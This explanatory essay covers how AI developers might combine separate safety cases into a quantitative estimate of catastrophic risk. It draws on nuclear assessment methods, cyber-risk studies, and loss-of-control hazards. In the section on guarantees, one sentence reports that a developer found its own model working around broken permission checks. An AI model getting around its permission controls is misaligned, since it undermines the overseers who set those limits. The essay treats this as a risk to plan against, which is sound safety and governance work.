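AI developers' separate safety cases resemble nuclear safety analyses that each cover a single accident. To estimate the total risk, developers would also need to model how each hazard could lead to the same kind of catastrophe and assign a probability to every step.

The EU's Code of Practice already asks companies to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

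### AI counterparts to the parts of a nuclear assessment

| Nuclear assessment | Possible AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event, such as a pipe break | A group starts an attack with the model's help, or the model starts a harmful action by itself | Attackers choose when and how to start |
| Frequency of the event | Number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year | Some records for cybercrime, very few for other hazards |
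| Safety system | Filters, monitoring, protection of the model's files | Tests show how often they fail against testers, not against real attackers |
| Path through the event tree | Steps from the first attempt to the harm | Attackers can switch to another path |
| Core damage | An agreed catastrophe | Someone has to define it |
| Deterministic analysis | Safety case for one hazard | No calculated outcome to compare with a fixed limit |

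Developers could use the definition of catastrophe in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law covers risks of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack and an epidemic can both meet this definition, so their probabilities could be added.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows how a developer might build the scenarios. Each combines the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. The lab treats unacceptable outcomes as red lines and scenarios that could lead to them as yellow lines. It tested 18 models in seven areas and placed most results in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can use these zones to decide when to add safeguards or stop, but they don't include probabilities that could be added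 together.

Loss of control resembles a reactor accident more closely than misuse does, because the machine itself creates the danger. With misuse, an analyst must separate the harm that AI adds from the harm that would have happened anyway, since criminals attacked computers long before they had AI. Loss of control has no such background level to subtract, but analysts also have no past rate from which to start estimating its risk.

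Some parts of a nuclear assessment have no good counterpart in an assessment of frontier AI. An engineer can divide a power system into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails and combine the results. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that nobody can divide a modern AI model this way. They compare assessing one to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

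Feakins and colleagues identify a related gap in safety cases for frontier AI, which often rely on developers looking for dangerous behaviour shortly before release and not finding it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests such as firing birds at them are only part of the evidence. Borrowing the structure of a nuclear assessment would not give AI developers the knowledge of their model's design that they lack.

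### A numerical method for AI risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The attacker must complete every necessary step to succeed.
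3. Estimate these figures for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of an AI model's ability, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how the figures would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the experts' ranges by simulation to obtain a range for the risk from the scenario.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by 20% each, and the damage per success by 10%, the expected damage almost doubles, to $19 million a year. A developer that looked only for a large change in one ability could miss this increase.

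### Nine models of cyber risk

Largely the same team tested the method on cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine models of attacks, ranging from an amateur altering an invoice to a state stealing secrets. The others include ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and sabotage of infrastructure.

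For the baseline, they used police and industry data, case studies and expert reviews. They measured AI ability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. Neither tests how well a model can deceive people, although several of the attacks depend on deception.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the effect of AI. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each had to give a best guess, a range and a degree of confidence for ten figures at each of five levels of AI ability, or 50 combinations in all. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

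For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues see a danger of circular reasoning when AI models help to estimate the risk from AI, and think the method needs much more validation.

The simulation draws all the figures in each run from the same expert. If one expert expects both more attackers and more successful attacks, both estimates are used in the same run. Drawing each figure from a different expert would separate these estimates and could understate the chance of a very high total.

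The models estimate yearly economic damage under three conditions: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and AI that can solve every task in the two benchmarks. The estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the 2025 AI, and was significantly higher still with AI that could solve every benchmark task.

Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Responses from the simulated experts suggested that existing AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall seems to come from their uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

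An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose an attack without AI has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $50 million, so the mean is $5.9 million. If an expert then predicts a cost of $2 million with AI and ignores the rare large loss, the estimated mean falls by about two-thirds even though the most likely loss has doubled.

Human and simulated experts can be compared only for ransomware against small companies. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these figures, the resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The humans' mean was also above the middle half of their own distribution, so a small chance of very large losses strongly affected it.

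One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers partly so that other experts could see which estimates they disagreed with.

### Why the nine results do not give a total

Murray and colleagues did not add together the risks from the nine scenarios or combine them with those from any other hazard. They recognise that someone deciding whether to release a model would want to know its effect on total cyber risk. But they had narrowed each scenario to make it easier to estimate, and covering much more of the total would require many more risk models.

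One problem with adding the nine figures is double counting. The scenario in which criminals steal and sell passwords includes the cost of later ransomware attacks, so an analyst would have to make sure that the ransomware scenarios did not include the same losses.

The figures also describe inherent rather than residual risk. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use everything the AI model can do, and they leave out most improvements in defence. They suggest multiplying the estimated risk by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the invented example, AI adds $9 million of damage a year, which would fall to about $2.7 million if attackers got past the safeguards in only 30% of cases.

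Omitting scenarios makes the sum too low, while assuming that attackers have full access and that defences stay unchanged may make it too high. The sum would therefore not be a reliable upper or lower limit on the total risk.

Finally, expected damage can't be converted directly into a probability of catastrophe. An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from 100 attacks costing $1 million each, or from a 5% chance of one attack costing $2 billion. Only the $2 billion attack would exceed California's $1 billion limit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss, and that rare, very large losses need a separate model.

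Jackson and colleagues had earlier proposed a design closer to this need. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, to estimate whether AI-enabled cyberattacks will exceed a chosen limit. The network includes defences, but in its standard form it can't contain loops, so it does not easily show attackers responding to a new defence and defenders responding in turn.

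### Biological weapons and loss of control

Numerical work on biological risk has started from questions about specific abilities. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper cites 2025 estimates by Righetti and Halstead, including one of how much the probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. This estimate links a measurable ability to a harm, but it covers only one type of attacker and one route.

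The rarity of biological attacks provides some evidence, because it limits how frequent they can be, but this limit is weak for catastrophes. Thirty years without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly frequency was below about 10%. The biological risk in the four-hazard example is 0.08%, more than a hundred times smaller. Past years also provide little evidence about attackers with a much better AI model.

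Cyber analysts have another advantage in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that real attackers use. Murray and colleagues could use its 14 broad tactics as a ready-made list of steps. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, manipulation or loss of control. Loss of control also has no past cases that analysts could use to check whether a list of scenarios is close to complete.

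Wisakanto and colleagues offer a method that does not need such a catalogue. The assessor reviews what the AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces paths from a feature of the system forward to possible harms, and from a harm back to the features that would make it possible. Tracing backwards can reveal a combination of features that a test of one ability would miss.

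Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities for each harmful scenario: that the model has the required ability, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. If these are 80%, 2% and 5%, the result is 0.08%. But if the last two figures could each be three times too high or too low, the risk could be anywhere from about 0.009% to 0.72%. This is why they use broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, rather than exact probabilities.

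Broad bands are sometimes enough for a decision. If four hazards each have a yearly risk between 0.001% and 0.01%, their total is at most 0.04%, within the 0.2% tolerance. If each is between 0.01% and 0.1%, the total could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.4%, so the assessor needs better evidence.

### Probabilities together with firm guarantees

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI.

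The guarantees are the harder part to provide. Engineers design a reactor from parts whose behaviour they understand, but an AI model's inner workings come from an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers to fit data. Its developer has no complete plan from which to predict what it will do in a new situation. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems with properties that developers can prove.

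Until then, guarantees may be easier to obtain for the ordinary software and equipment around a model than for the model itself. In the four-hazard example, stolen files account for 0.03 percentage points of the biological risk. A system that ruled out theft would remove that risk and whatever theft adds to the other hazards. The guarantee would have to hold against the model as well as outsiders, since Anthropic has found its own model working around broken permission checks.

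Touzet and colleagues also suggest that developers should build the risk models, independent experts should audit them, and regulators should compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. They leave the level of that tolerance to policymakers.

### No record of catastrophes to check against

An insurer can check a flood model against decades of floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models have no such record, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can show that a model is right without testing it against outcomes, but waiting for a catastrophe to test it would defeat its purpose.

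Early reactor studies also had too few accidents to check their estimates of total risk, but the *Reactor Safety Study* still identified small pipe breaks as a neglected danger. This is a good reason to build AI risk models to find neglected scenarios. It is a weaker reason to trust those models' estimates of total risk, because reactor analysts could at least count failed pumps and valves.

Developers can test parts of an AI risk model in a similar way. In a controlled trial, some novices attempt a task with an AI model and others without it. If a risk model assumes that AI doubles novices' success rate and the trial finds no difference, the assumption needs to change. Such trials are expensive, each covers only certain AI models, and nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers.

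Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert would notice bad inputs. They secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities in a cyber model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the original probabilities were accurate.

### Attackers who adapt and models that improve

Unlike pipe failures, attacks are aimed at the weakest safeguard. Suppose all attackers use a method that succeeds 5% of the time, and a new filter cuts this to 0.1%. A risk model that assumes attackers won't change methods would predict a 0.1% success rate. If they switch to another method that works 1% of the time, the real rate is ten times the prediction.

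An analyst can reduce this error by assuming that attackers choose the best method still available to them. That works only for methods the analyst knows about. Jackson and colleagues also mention simulations in which attackers and defenders respond to each other, but these need more inputs and so add more uncertainty.

AI also progresses so quickly that a risk estimate may be out of date within months. Murray and colleagues try to address this by linking risk to benchmark scores. When a new AI model scores higher, a developer can look up the corresponding risk without asking the experts again.

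The link is useful only while the benchmark still distinguishes between AI models. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. The figures for the best AI of October 2025 are therefore well out of date, and harder tests would need new expert estimates.

Those estimates can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert per scenario, so a single group might need nine months for nine scenarios. By comparison, Anthropic released two versions of Fable about two months apart. Participants in the workshop favoured updating a risk model when the evidence changes, for example after a much more capable release, rather than only on fixed dates. They also worried that the field lacked the resources to keep up.

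### Hazards missing from the list

A sum includes only the scenarios that somebody has thought of and chosen to model. The methodology paper's categories of attacker, target and method allow 560 combinations, and the cyber study modelled nine scenarios. Many combinations are unrealistic or nearly identical, so the nine may represent much more than 2% of the risk, but nobody knows the actual share. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

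Jackson and colleagues conclude that many present methods may give only a lower limit on risk. A lower limit can still settle some decisions. In the four-hazard example, the listed hazards already add up to 0.28%, which exceeds the model's 0.2% tolerance, and any missing hazards could only raise the total. But if the listed hazards added up to 0.16%, the model would pass only if the missing hazards added no more than 0.04%.

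Risk modellers can represent missing paths with a "leak" term, an extra probability that the harm happens in some way the model does not include. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, but they acknowledged that they had not covered every path, so zero must be too low.

Choosing a better value is difficult, but two teams could start by listing scenarios separately and comparing their lists. If the first team lists 40 scenarios and the second lists 30, with 20 in common, then the second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 are missing. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

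This estimate will usually be too low, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things. It also counts scenarios without measuring how dangerous they are. A few omissions can matter a great deal. In the NRC's reactor study, internal events and floods made up less than half of the total, so an assessment limited to them would have missed more than half.

### Figures that look more exact than they are

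More detail can make a risk model less reliable. Each added step requires another estimate, and the number of possible links between estimates grows faster than the number of steps. Five estimates form 10 pairs, while ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat the estimates as independent, although AI abilities tend to improve together. For example, an AI model that is better at writing malicious software is probably also better at hiding it.

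One recommendation is to build several risk models with different assumptions and compare the results. If the models agree, confidence in the answer rises, provided they don't all share the same mistake. If they disagree, analysts can look for the assumption responsible.

Risk models that give very different totals may still agree on which safeguard would help most. This agreement helps a developer decide how to spend its safety budget, but it doesn't settle whether to release the AI model. If one risk model gives a total of 0.05% and another gives 0.5%, the first is below the tolerance of 0.2% and the second is above it.

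Despite these problems, a developer has to judge the combined risk, because releasing a model means accepting all of it. Writing that judgement down as a range lets others challenge it and avoids suggesting more precision than the evidence supports.

### A total that could excuse one bad hazard

A developer with an overall tolerance might use it to justify a release that a single hazard should have stopped. Suppose the biological risk is 0.17% and the other three risks are 0.01% each. The total of 0.20% meets the overall tolerance, even though the biological risk is well above the per-hazard threshold of 0.1%.

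The remedy is to keep both limits, as NEI 18-04 does for reactors. A developer can also add red lines like Shanghai AI Lab's, which require suspending development or release if any one is crossed.

### The least an integrated judgement could contain

No developer could produce the equivalent of the NRC's reactor study for its next AI model. A developer could still write a much shorter assessment with five parts: a harm and time period common to all the hazards, a range for each hazard, a search for dependencies between them, an allowance for unlisted hazards, and a named decision-maker.

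The measure might cover any event within a year of release that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition should make clear whether the figures include all such events or only those that would not have happened without the model. Each team would then convert its findings to this measure. A team that couldn't would have to explain why, and the assessment could not present the remaining figures as a complete total.

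With invented ranges, the four-hazard example might look like this:

| Source of risk | Lowest plausible | Mean | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.20% |
| Cyberattack | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.15% |
| Loss of control | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.40% |
| Manipulation | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Unlisted hazards | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| **Sum** | **0.08%** | **0.32%** | **1.00%** |

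The sums in the outer columns are for cases where every estimate is wrong in the same direction, so the true total is more likely to lie between them. Loss of control accounts for more than 40% of the difference between the two sums, so better evidence about it would probably narrow the range most. The allowance for unlisted hazards is only a seventh of the risk from the listed ones, which may be too little for a new technology.

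The developer can start looking for dependencies without numbers, by listing the tests, software, staff and assumptions that several safety cases share. If all four teams rely on the same capability tests, the developer should state in the assessment whether the teams' ranges already allow for those tests being wrong. The developer should not reduce the sum of the risks to account for overlap without good evidence.

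Someone also has to accept the result. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer already decide, but the combined assessment would give them an overall range to accept or reject as well as separate verdicts. Workshop participants wanted outside evaluators to be able to challenge a developer's risk model, and opposed letting one organisation both help a developer and audit it. They also supported sharing a risk model's broad findings widely, while reserving detailed scenarios, parameters and parts of its structure for trusted technical bodies. The public could then see the overall range and the main hazards behind it, and the technical bodies could check the details.
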